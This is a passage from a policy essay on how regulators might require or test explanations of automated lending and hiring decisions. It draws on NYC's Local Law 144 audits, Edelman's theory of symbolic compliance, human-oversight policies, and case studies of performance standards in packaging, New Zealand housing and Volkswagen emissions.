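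The health study *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) supports her. It compared an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, with several opaque models on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above one without it. In one set of tests, the additive model had an AUC of 0.8430, while the best opaque model, a neural network called TabICL, had 0.8440. The additive model took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

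Results from credit data are less favourable. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles beat logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. Their own results on Taiwanese credit card data imply an AUC of 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for an ensemble of trees. In 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the ensemble would rank about 56 more pairs correctly than logistic regression. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3, a large model trained in advance for use on tables, had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 credit default datasets tested.

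These results do not refute Rudin, because plain logistic regression is a weak representative of interpretable models. Additive models that include pairs of features can learn how two features interact, but logistic regression can do so only if someone adds the terms by hand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that Rudin co-wrote, finds no evidence of a general conflict between accuracy and interpretability but says that extremely small models almost always lose accuracy. A lender should therefore measure how much accuracy it would lose by using the best interpretable model it can build.

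Lenders that buy their scores face another obstacle, because some vendors have a reason to defend opaque models even where they are no more accurate. Rudin points out that companies charging for each prediction could lose their profits if customers used an interpretable model instead. If the model consists of three short rules, for example, a lender that has seen them can apply them without paying anybody.

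### Explaining some applicants better than others

Kanziga and colleagues test a compromise in which a scorecard makes the first prediction and an ensemble of trees then corrects it. Their hybrid roughly matches the accuracy of a full ensemble on the Taiwanese data, and for each applicant it shows what share of the result came from the scorecard.

The compromise leaves a lot unexplained. The researchers call a prediction fully interpretable when the scorecard supplies at least 90% of it, a cut-off they describe as indicative. Only 6.3% of the Taiwanese test cases met that cut-off.

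In survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, the share of people whose predictions fell into the most opaque category was also 18 percentage points higher in rural areas than in urban ones, and 32 points higher among people with primary schooling or less than among those with more education. The model predicted who had a bank account, as a proxy for whom a lender would accept, so these gaps may not appear in models that predict loan defaults. But a lender that made the same compromise could report good explanations on average while giving the worst ones to the applicants least able to challenge them.

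### Choosing a model for its explanations

Equally accurate models can rely on different facts, so a lender can choose among them by how their explanations will look. Suppose it trains fifty such models. One relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, so its refusal letters would have to mention where she lives. Another relies on how long she has been at her address and which shops she uses. Its letters would sound more innocent, although those facts may reveal much the same thing as the postcode.

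Günther and colleagues cite Sharma and others (2024) on how developers can exploit disagreement between explanation methods to build models that always come with "harmless" explanations. Testing each explanation for faithfulness might not expose this, because the model may really use the innocent-sounding facts in the explanation. Explanations can also be manipulated outright, so a reassuring one is weak evidence that the model is fair.

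The lender's choice should be judged by whether its decisions change, whatever its motive. A lender that drops the postcode because it would be embarrassed to put it in a letter may be doing what legislators hoped for. Suppose the lender refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants from a poor district when its model uses the postcode. If it refuses 395 of them with the replacement model, it has mainly changed the reasons it gives in its letters. If it refuses 250 and defaults do not rise, the duty to explain has helped people who should have received loans. A regulator could make this comparison if lenders had to keep the models they rejected as well as the one they chose.

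The firm's other responses can also be either an improvement or a distortion:

| Response | The change the law intended | Harmful distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to a simpler model | Applicants get true reasons and the lender loses little accuracy | A crude model refuses people whom a better interpretable model would have approved |
| Restructuring the process | Staff examine the cases and make the decisions | Staff approve the same scores under a new job title |
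| Withdrawing the product | A system that nobody could justify disappears | A useful system disappears, or older exempt products stay on sale, as on California's frozen handgun list |
| Choosing a model with acceptable explanations | The lender stops relying on facts it cannot defend | The reasons change but the refusals do not |

### New York City's hiring law

Some of the best evidence on these responses comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which demands something easier than an explanation. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, or scores them above the median. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The notice must also identify the qualifications and characteristics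 that the tool assesses, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

Employers can calculate selection rates without any advance in interpretability, though they may have trouble getting data from their vendors. The law does not even forbid tools with bad results. If employers avoid a duty like this one, there is little reason to expect better compliance when the duty is technically difficult.

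In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Eighteen employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices, but only 11 had posted both. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about jobs that do not require a degree.

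The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because outsiders cannot see whether an employer uses a tool in a way the law covers. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the firm can tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A year later, Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) reported that the strict definition had allowed most employers to conclude the same.

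An employer can escape the definition with a small change. The law applies if the employer gives 40% of the weight to a tool's score, 30% to an interview and 30% to a written test. If it lowers the tool's weight to 33% and splits the rest equally, the tool no longer outweighs any other criterion. Many of the same people would still get the job, but the employer would no longer owe them an audit or a notice.

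Other employers stopped using automated hiring tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it had dropped them for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported a similar reaction. Candidates may gain if an employer drops a biased tool, but the law requires no audit of the human recruiters who take over, so nobody knows whether they are fairer.

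Some employers paid for an audit and kept the results to themselves, according to auditors interviewed for a companion study. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published table of unequal selection rates could help a rejected candidate win a much larger discrimination case. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios fell below 0.8, the level below which US regulators generally suspect discrimination, but the auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish them.

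### What the published audits contained

An employer could publish an audit without telling candidates much. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although the law doesn't cover all such software.

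They judged the audits inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because many applicants had not stated their sex or race. Missing answers can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 0.8 of the men's, just high enough to avoid suspicion. Suppose the tool also rejects 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

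Several employers or auditors also replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so only people who had saved the old one could compare the two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also leaves open how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it. Two auditors could follow the rules, examine the same tool and reach different results.

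### How the city enforced the law

New York State's Comptroller audited how New York City enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

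If all 17 problems were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. At that rate, the sham explanation in the lender's calculation would cost about €1.1 million on average, compared with €3 million for an honest switch. The actual chance of detection across the city may have been even lower, because these 32 companies had at least published something an inspector could read.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it dependent on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Complaints are a poor basis for enforcing this law because a candidate who never received a notice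 may not know a tool assessed her.

The chance of being caught has probably risen since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, came from the federal consumer protection agency with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and decide in advance who will respond if the department contacts them. WilmerHale stands to gain business from clients who worry about enforcement, but the additional analysts do address the weakness state auditors found.

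### Compliance as a symbol

Employers in New York could often stay silent because nobody could tell whether they were required to produce a document. Lenders are more likely to send something, because an applicant who is refused a loan knows when she has received no reasons.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how firms respond in such situations. She studied the US civil rights laws of the 1960s, which prohibited discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they show attention to the law whether or not they change who gets hired and promoted.

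In her theory, personnel managers and lawyers then spread these structures from firm to firm until they looked like normal good practice. Judges began to treat having them as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked. The firms subject to the law thereby helped decide what it required. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and her colleagues, examined federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time.

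The same process can affect duties to explain AI decisions, because phrases such as "meaningful information" and "main elements of the decision" leave much for industry practice to define. Suppose a few large vendors sell software that adds a SHAP chart and four standard sentences to every refusal letter. Trade associations recommend it, regulators see it everywhere, and a judge eventually asks whether a lender followed the industry's usual practice. By then, the court may no longer consider whether the explanation was true.

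Guo and colleagues believe that finance has already reached this stage and call the current situation "regulatory compliance theater". Their evidence mainly concerns what explanation methods cannot do for language models. It shows that lenders using such models could fake compliance, but not how many do.

New York's experience also suggests a limit to Edelman's theory that firms create symbols of compliance to protect themselves. A published table of selection rates can become evidence against the firm that published it, while a letter with four bland reasons carries less risk. If legislators require numbers, firms may therefore conceal more, whereas a requirement for prose may lead to more uninformative explanations.

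Edelman thought symbolic structures could have real effects. A firm may appoint an equal opportunity officer for appearances, but she may take the job seriously. Likewise, a bank may set up an explanation team to satisfy a supervisor, and the team may still notice that the model penalises applicants for an absurd reason.

### Nominal human oversight

Putting a person in charge of an algorithm can also be symbolic. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume abilities people mostly lack. Research shows that people often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and that explanations do not reliably help them tell the two apart.

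Green's second objection is that this kind of oversight itself causes harm. It reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, a front-line employee who had little real control gets the blame, while the people who bought or built the system escape it. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works. He also proposes that the public should be able to review that case before the agency adopts the system.

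His evidence comes from government, but lenders have a legal reason to add a nominal reviewer. They might hope that the reviewer's signature exempts their decisions from the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated processing, although the *SCHUFA* judgment makes this harder. The banks in the ECB's workshops said that people make the credit decisions with support from AI, except for some small retail loans. Their description doesn't show how much the people contribute to those decisions.

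If a loan officer accepts 98% of a model's recommendations, she may be rubber-stamping them, or the model may be right 98% of the time. A bank could check whether she is reviewing them carefully, without having to explain the model, by slipping 50 files with known errors, such as a mistyped income, into her normal work. She is exercising real oversight if she catches 40 of them, but not if she catches three.

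Loan officers also learn little about unjustified refusals, the errors that matter most to applicants. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but it usually never finds out that someone it refused would have repaid. Even a conscientious officer may therefore get better at spotting bad loans without getting better at spotting unjustified refusals.

### Whether imperfect explanations discipline firms

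Supporters of explanation duties can reply that even rough explanations make firms behave better, because firms will avoid decisions that would look bad when explained. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested this idea in *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), using a mathematical model and real credit data.

In their model, a regulator and a lender want somewhat different things, and the regulator cannot understand the lender's whole scoring system. The regulator can either ban all but simple systems or allow any system whose short explanation looks acceptable. The researchers prove that the ban is best only when the regulator's ideal scoring system is easier to describe than the difference between what the two sides want. If the conflict is narrow, such as a disagreement about one group of borrowers, a well-chosen explanation can reveal it while the lender keeps the accuracy of a complex system.

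They then built a credit score from more than 500 facts about over 200,000 US borrowers. Without regulation, the lender would approve non-minority applicants at a rate 4.5 percentage points higher than minority applicants. They compared three restrictions:

| Restriction on the lender | Effect on the gap in approval rates | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A simple linear model with a few facts | Narrows by only 1.0 point | Considerably worse |
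| A complex model with an acceptable general explanation | Narrows to 0.9 points | Remains good |
| A complex model with an acceptable explanation of the facts most related to group differences | Narrows to almost zero | Remains good |

None of the explanations described the whole model, yet two of them greatly reduced the disparity. The lender in this experiment chose a model because its explanation would be acceptable, much like the lender that wanted to keep the postcode out of its letters. This choice benefited minority applicants because the regulator had decided what the explanation must cover and the explanation was accurate about what it covered. The result is also evidence against replacing every complex model with a simple one, though the simple model was a linear regression on a few variables and a good additive model might have done better.

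The experiment's conditions favour the reply. The simulated lender obeys the restriction and never submits a false explanation, as if it were certain to be caught, and the regulator knows what to look for. An explanation designed to expose racial disparities could miss unfairness to older applicants. When the explanation instead summarised the model's average behaviour, 0.9 points of the racial gap remained.

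A refusal letter usually meets none of these conditions, because the lender chooses the explanation method, the letter covers one decision, and its reader cannot rerun the model. Post-hoc explanations may also carry little information about other applicants, so even many honest letters might not reveal a disparity. A regulator can therefore use imperfect explanations to discipline a firm when it defines them, checks them and applies them to thousands of decisions. There is much less evidence that letters to individual applicants have this effect, although a lender that expects to defend its reasons in court, as Dun & Bradstreet had to, has some incentive to drop reasons it could not defend.

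## Rules that fix the method, the result or the management process

Legislators who make lenders explain why they refuse loans hope this will lead to fairer decisions. They could instead limit unfair decisions and let lenders choose how to meet the limit, or require each lender to find and control the risks of its own system. Regulators of buildings, cars, food and medicines have tried all three approaches, with very uneven results.

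### One hazard, three rules

Small children find medicines at home and swallow them. Suppose a legislature wants aspirin manufacturers to prevent this.

A method standard specifies how a company must meet a legal requirement. For example, a law meant to keep children from opening bottles might require a cap that opens only when someone pushes down and turns it at the same time. Inspectors check for the cap, so a manufacturer that fits it has complied even if children learn to open it. A manufacturer with a better idea must wait for the law to change.

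A performance standard sets a result and leaves the means to the manufacturer. The United States has such a rule for the packaging of aspirin and many other household products. In a test, at least 85% of young children must fail to open the package within five minutes, and at least 80% within ten. At least 90% of adults must be able to open it and close it again properly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which runs the scheme, does not approve or endorse any particular design.

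A management-based standard requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and document what it does. Each manufacturer would have to study how children get hold of its tablets, choose precautions, train staff, follow up reports of poisonings and revise its plan. An inspector would read the plan and the records, so a manufacturer could satisfy the inspector and still sell a bottle that many children can open.

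*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes the three forms by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes. A management-based standard applies when the firm plans, a method standard when it acts, and a performance standard once its work has produced an outcome.

### When one duty fits two categories

How to classify a rule depends on the goal. If the goal is a bottle that children cannot open, the American packaging test fixes a result. But the legislature presumably wanted fewer poisoned children, and for that goal the test fixes a method, because it relies on packaging instead of locked cupboards or warnings to parents. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) distinguishes performance standards by how specific the required outcome is and how close it comes to the regulator's real aim, among other things.

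A duty to "provide an explanation" can likewise fix a method or a result, depending on its purpose. If legislators want fair lending decisions, it fixes a method, because they expect the step of explaining to make decisions fairer. If they want applicants to understand their refusals, it fixes a result and lets the lender choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer make this point about disclosure rules in general, and they count disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation when its purpose is to make managers notice what their firm is doing. The duty works this way when a lender drops postcodes from its model to keep them out of its refusal letters.

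The test for whether a duty to explain has failed depends on the duty's goal. Someone who sees explanations as a means to fairness should compare lenders' decisions with and without the duty. Someone who values understanding for its own sake should ask applicants what they learned from their letters. A law could do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Which form suits which industry

Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms can usually find out how to prevent a harm more cheaply than the government can, but lack the motivation to do so. Because information is expensive, the best form of rule depends on how cheaply the regulator can measure the result and how uniform the industry is. They call an industry uniform if most firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays much the same over time. If information cost the government nothing, it could use any of the three forms equally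 well, because it could write a perfect method into law, put the right price on every harm or judge every firm's plan.

| | Uniform industry | Varied or fast-changing industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Method or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Result costly to measure** | Method standard | Management-based standard |

A regulator can require one good method of every firm if the firms in an industry are similar, but if they vary, the method can be much better value for some than for others. Suppose a €1 million filter would remove 100 tonnes of pollution at a large factory and two tonnes at a small one. The cost per tonne would be €10,000 at the large factory and €500,000 at the small one. A performance standard would let the small factory look for something cheaper, such as a different solvent, but the standard could still be too strict for that factory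 if every firm must meet the same limit.

Meat processing belongs in the bottom right of the table because plants differ and American inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the points in its process where it could prevent contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any breach.

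The department kept its old inspections alongside the plans and added an enforceable limit on Salmonella, as Peter May describes in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2004). It lacked the data to set such a limit for E. coli, so inspectors checked that plants ran tests, regardless of the results. Many inspectors had too little training in microbiology to judge a plan. One ConAgra plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of beef linked to an E. coli outbreak.

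A management-based standard can also be weaker than this. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but they do not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the advantages of this form are only potential, because firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public unless the regulator can force them to. Under the theory, management-based standards are largely a fallback for cases in which the regulator can neither measure the result nor name a good method.

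### How performance standards go wrong

Firms react to being measured, but the theory treats the cost of measurement as fixed. Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, gave these reactions more weight in his later work. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), he calls the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural" and describes four ways they fall short.

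Rules that fix the result do not end conflict, since businesses and environmental groups have both sued the EPA over its emission limits. Firms can cheat on the measurement. They can also "teach to the test", satisfying the measurement legally in a way that suits them better than the public. And a regulator may measure one goal while firms sacrifice another. American officials first tested airbags with dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

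Coglianese concedes that any type of rule can have these faults. He thinks performance standards may make some of them worse by focusing attention on a narrow target, so the test matters a good deal.

### Two hundred children and a bottle

The packaging test is among the better ones. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) describes the original version, which used 200 children aged 42 to 51 months, working in pairs. If a child had not opened the package after five minutes, the tester showed both children how to do it, told them they could use their teeth and gave them five more minutes. A separate panel of 100 adults aged 18 to 45 had five minutes to open and close the package.

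In a study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), Gregory Rodgers, a researcher at the commission, credited child-resistant packaging with a 45% fall in yearly child deaths from swallowing prescription drugs, or about 460 lives saved since 1974. *Chasing red herrings* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2018) cites a later staff estimate that the packaging rules as a whole saved more than 900 lives. The commission was assessing its own programme, but Chen and colleagues also cite a systematic review that associates such packaging with lower child mortality.

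The test measured whether children could open a closed package, not whether adults would keep it closed at home. Many adults found the caps so awkward that they stopped using them. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left the cap off, 389 had moved the contents to another container and 232 had fitted an ordinary cap. In each group, between 42% and 59% said they did so because the cap was hard to use. In a study of about 2,000 cases in which children had swallowed medicines, 18% of the reclosable containers already had a loose or missing cap. A cap that was harder for everyone to open scored better in the test with children but then went unused at home.

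The commission replaced the young adults with people aged 50 to 70 and gave them only one minute in a second round. It announced its concerns in January 1983, published the final rule in July 1995 and did not enforce the new adult test until January 1998. The old test was saving lives during those years, so the delay did less harm than it would have if the test had not worked at all.

### Houses that nobody could test

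New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code in 1991, so that builders could use cheaper and newer techniques. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) describes how builders then combined several changes made for separate reasons. They built Mediterranean-style walls with a continuous outer skin, left no drainage cavity behind it and framed the houses in untreated timber. Each change removed a defence against damp, so when the outer skin leaked, the frame rotted.

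*Regulating the Building Industry*, a Regulatory Toolkit chapter by Brent Layton, reports the most thorough estimate of the damage, made by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers. They estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had the problem. For the consensus figure of 42,000 homes, repairs and related costs came to NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, or about NZ$269,000 per home.

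Officials measured very little that would have predicted this. The code did not specify in detail how walls had to perform to keep out rain, and neither local councils nor private certifiers could judge how a new cladding system would perform. The law required no inspections during construction. Developers could choose between the council and private certifiers, many of whom were poorly trained, and May calls the result a race to the bottom in approvals.

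According to Scoop's *Building report ‘sobering’ says Minister* (2002), the minister responsible responded to an inquiry's report by saying that no building constructed in compliance with the code had yet been found to leak, and that the difficulty lay in "determining when buildings comply". The first claim is close to circular, because the code requires a house to keep water out, so a leaking house hardly complies. The second identifies why the rule failed, which is that New Zealand had set a goal without a way to check whether a house met it before a family moved in. Scoop reports that the inquiry also criticised the code for putting too little emphasis on homes being weathertight and durable.

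Symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, but the crisis became public only in 2002. By the time owners sued, many of the builders' companies no longer existed, so the people who had chosen the cheap walls often paid nothing. Councils shared liability with the builders and paid most of the cost.

People disagree about how much of this was the fault of performance standards. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where codes were more prescriptive. May concludes that a prescriptive code would not have prevented the problem in New Zealand but would very likely have exposed it before it became a crisis. Vancouver, for instance, suspended the technique until Canada had updated its code.

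Layton doubts that the reform did net harm. He estimates its net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values and calculates that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset it. This calculation does not show that builders achieved that gain. Even if they had, a national gain would have done little for people whose houses were rotting.

New Zealand kept a performance-based code but made it more conservative in 2004, and it is still debating who should pay. A bill that passed its first reading in July 2026 would make each party liable only for its own share of the work, according to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026). That change alone would leave owners to cover the share of any builder that had disappeared. The bill therefore also requires warranties for most new homes and for major renovations, which will matter more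 to owners than the change in liability.

### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a numerical emissions limit, and the laboratory instruments that checked them were accurate. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

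The software used steering wheel position, vehicle speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These inputs matched the official test procedure exactly. On test rollers, for example, a car speeds up and slows down while nobody steers.

The EPA measured cars' emissions in the laboratory and used the results as a guide to emissions on the road. Volkswagen's deception began to come to light in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation analysed what its cars emitted in use, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

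The agency had seen almost the same trick in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, but after some time on the open road the onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to improve engine response, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess emissions at over a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers settled for $83 million, which was then a record for the agency and came to about $20,000 for each of those deaths.

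Volkswagen paid far more, including a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. A week after accusing the company in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software. Coglianese and Nash argue that the agency could have anticipated the scandal from its experience with trucks.

### What a performance standard needs

The three cases suggest five conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

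| Condition | Child-resistant packages | New Zealand houses | Volkswagen diesels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on the result | Yes, though ease of use for older adults came late | Only in general terms | Yes |
| The test predicts the harm | Mostly, but it missed what adults did at home | There was no accepted test for new cladding | Only if the car behaves on the road as it does in the laboratory |
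| Firms cannot recognise or game the test | Largely | No, developers could pick the certifier | No |
| Harm shows in time to act | Yes, in hospital and death records | No, it stayed inside the walls for years | No, drivers could not notice it |
| The regulator can check | Yes | No | Yes, but it did not check on the road |

Agreeing on a result is harder when the result includes deaths. In a survey that May cites, only 20% of officials who help write American building codes were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life. Without such a number, a performance standard for fire safety tends to require "reasonable" protection, and the engineers who design the building decide what that means.

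A valid test also needs enough data. A package that suits 90% of older adults will fail a test with a panel of 100 about 40% of the time. A package that suits only 85% has about a 10% chance of passing, so a manufacturer that quietly recruited new panels would have a better than even chance of passing it within seven attempts. The commission considered testing borderline packages on up to 400 adults but kept the panel at 100 after industry complained about the burden.

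The condition about gaming conflicts with a fair demand from firms. They want a published, repeatable test so that they know what to design for, but software can detect a test that is the same every time. A regulator can reduce the conflict by publishing the limit and the range of conditions it covers, then choosing the conditions of each test at random and buying the products from ordinary shops. Child-resistant packaging needs less of this protection because a cap works the same way in a test room and in a kitchen.

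Waiting for harm does not work when failures are rare. Suppose a regulator wants to show that reactors have a serious accident less than once in 10,000 years of operation. It would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to be 95% confident. The 103 commercial nuclear plants that May counted in the United States would take about 290 years to accumulate that much operation. Regulators therefore use substitutes, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and must show that these predict accidents.

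A performance standard can reduce the number of rules a government has to write but increase the expertise it has to employ, because checking takes people as well as instruments. Inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine inspections at a typical American nuclear site with two reactors, looking at how the operators find and correct problems.

### When to fix the method

The main attraction of a method standard is that compliance is easy to check. The regulator does the difficult analysis once, and after that staff without much specialist training can carry out inspections. This helps most where results are slow to appear. For example, an inspector can see in a minute whether a wall has a drainage cavity, but cannot tell whether the wall will be dry in ten years.

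Prescriptive rules also help small firms. Suppose it costs €50,000 to prove that a new kind of wall is waterproof. A company that builds 1,000 houses spends €50 per house on the proof, while one that builds two spends €25,000 per house. The small builder will either follow somebody else's design or guess. Zuccollo and Hensen compare prescriptive regulation to a recipe, which tells builders what to do and gives buyers reasonable certainty about what they will get. May's review of earlier research suggests that large firms may be better placed to use the freedom that performance standards give.

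The case for method standards is also strong where failures would be rare and grave, because a regulator cannot rely on repeated disasters to learn the right limit. American nuclear regulation long relied on prescriptive rules for this type of hazard. When the regulator began to focus inspections on the greatest estimated risks and on performance indicators, 60% of the staff who answered questions about the change thought it would reduce safety margins. Although they may have been defending familiar habits, these staff also had knowledge of the plants.

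A rule that fixes the method can be wrong or go out of date. If a legally required wall design leaks, it leaks in every house that follows the law. Firms that must install a particular device may also overlook better solutions. Coglianese and Lazer note that a factory with a compulsory pollution filter may never consider using less of the polluting chemical.

A regulator can combine the two forms by setting the result in law and publishing approved methods that count as compliance. A small builder can then follow an approved method, while a firm with a new method has to prove that it works equally well. New Zealand's 1991 building law provided for approved methods, but the inquiry into the leaking houses found none for keeping out the weather. Builders had to use their own methods, and the councils and certifiers who approved these methods could not tell whether they would work.

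## What a results-based rule for AI would measure, and the case against it

A legislature could drop the duty to explain the refused €10,000 loan and instead require the lender to keep bad decisions below a fixed limit. The lender could then use any model it liked, including one that nobody understands. Guo and colleagues, who want lenders to wait for better explanation methods before using language models, list this kind of outcome-based regulation as one counterargument to their position.

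The legislature would have to choose what to measure. Four results cover most of what people hope to gain from explanations:

| Result | How a regulator could test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Compare decisions with what borrowers later did, and lend to a random sample of refused applicants | Mistakes about kinds of applicant too rare to appear in the sample |
| Gaps between groups | Compare approval rates and error rates | A mistake that affects one person |
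| Errors corrected on appeal | Appeal on behalf of test applicants whose files contain a planted mistake | Mistakes that nobody thought to plant |
| Ability to predict the model | Ask people to predict new decisions, with and without an explanation | Whether the decisions are justified |

### Mistaken refusals

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can count only its mistaken approvals. If it approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 300 of them default, it knows that 5% of its approvals were mistakes. But its records would look the same whether 1,000 or 3,600 of the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid. A rule that limited only defaults would even reward the lender for refusing more good borrowers.

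The only direct remedy is to lend to some of these people. Suppose the lender picks 400 refused applicants at random, gives them loans, and 280 repay. It can then estimate that 70% of all the people it refused would have repaid, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If each default costs €6,000, the experiment costs €720,000, less the interest from the borrowers who repaid. Some of the 120 who defaulted will be worse off than if the lender had refused them again. A cheaper method is to follow refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but another lender selected those people, so they probably repay more often than the rest.

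A refusal can be reasonable even if the applicant would have repaid. A lender that needs a 90% chance of repayment to break even can reasonably refuse a group in which 70% repay. The regulator should therefore look for types of applicant whom the lender refuses even though at least 90% of them repay. But dividing the sample by type soon leaves too few people in each group to measure this reliably. If the sample includes 40 people with short credit histories and 36 of them repay, the true repayment rate for such people could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

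A results-based rule can also measure the wrong result. Huang and Grote mention research showing that health costs may not adequately capture health needs. A model could pass a test of how accurately it predicts costs, yet a hospital that used it to allocate care could overlook sick patients whose past care had cost little.

### Gaps between groups

Lenders can calculate approval rates much more easily, if they know which group each applicant belongs to. But small lenders will struggle to tell a real gap from chance. If a lender approves 60% of 200 applicants from one group and 54% of 200 from another, the margin of error on the six-point gap is almost ten points. The lender would need about 1,070 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

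The legislature would also have to decide whether to limit gaps between groups in error rates or in approval rates. Suppose 800 of 1,000 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 600 of 1,000 in another. A perfect model would approve those 1,400 people and make no errors in either group. But its approval rate for the second group would be 75% of the rate for the first, which is below the 80% threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign in hiring. To equalise approval rates, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay, approve people who would default, or do both. The difference in repayment may itself result from past discrimination, which is a reason to help the second group, but legislators can't determine by measurement how much of that help should come from lenders.

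### Appeals and understanding

Lenders could report how many appeals succeed, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many refusals were wrong. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 refused applicants appeal and the lender reverses 60 refusals. It has corrected 60% of its mistakes if it wrongly refused 100 people, but only 10% if it wrongly refused 600.

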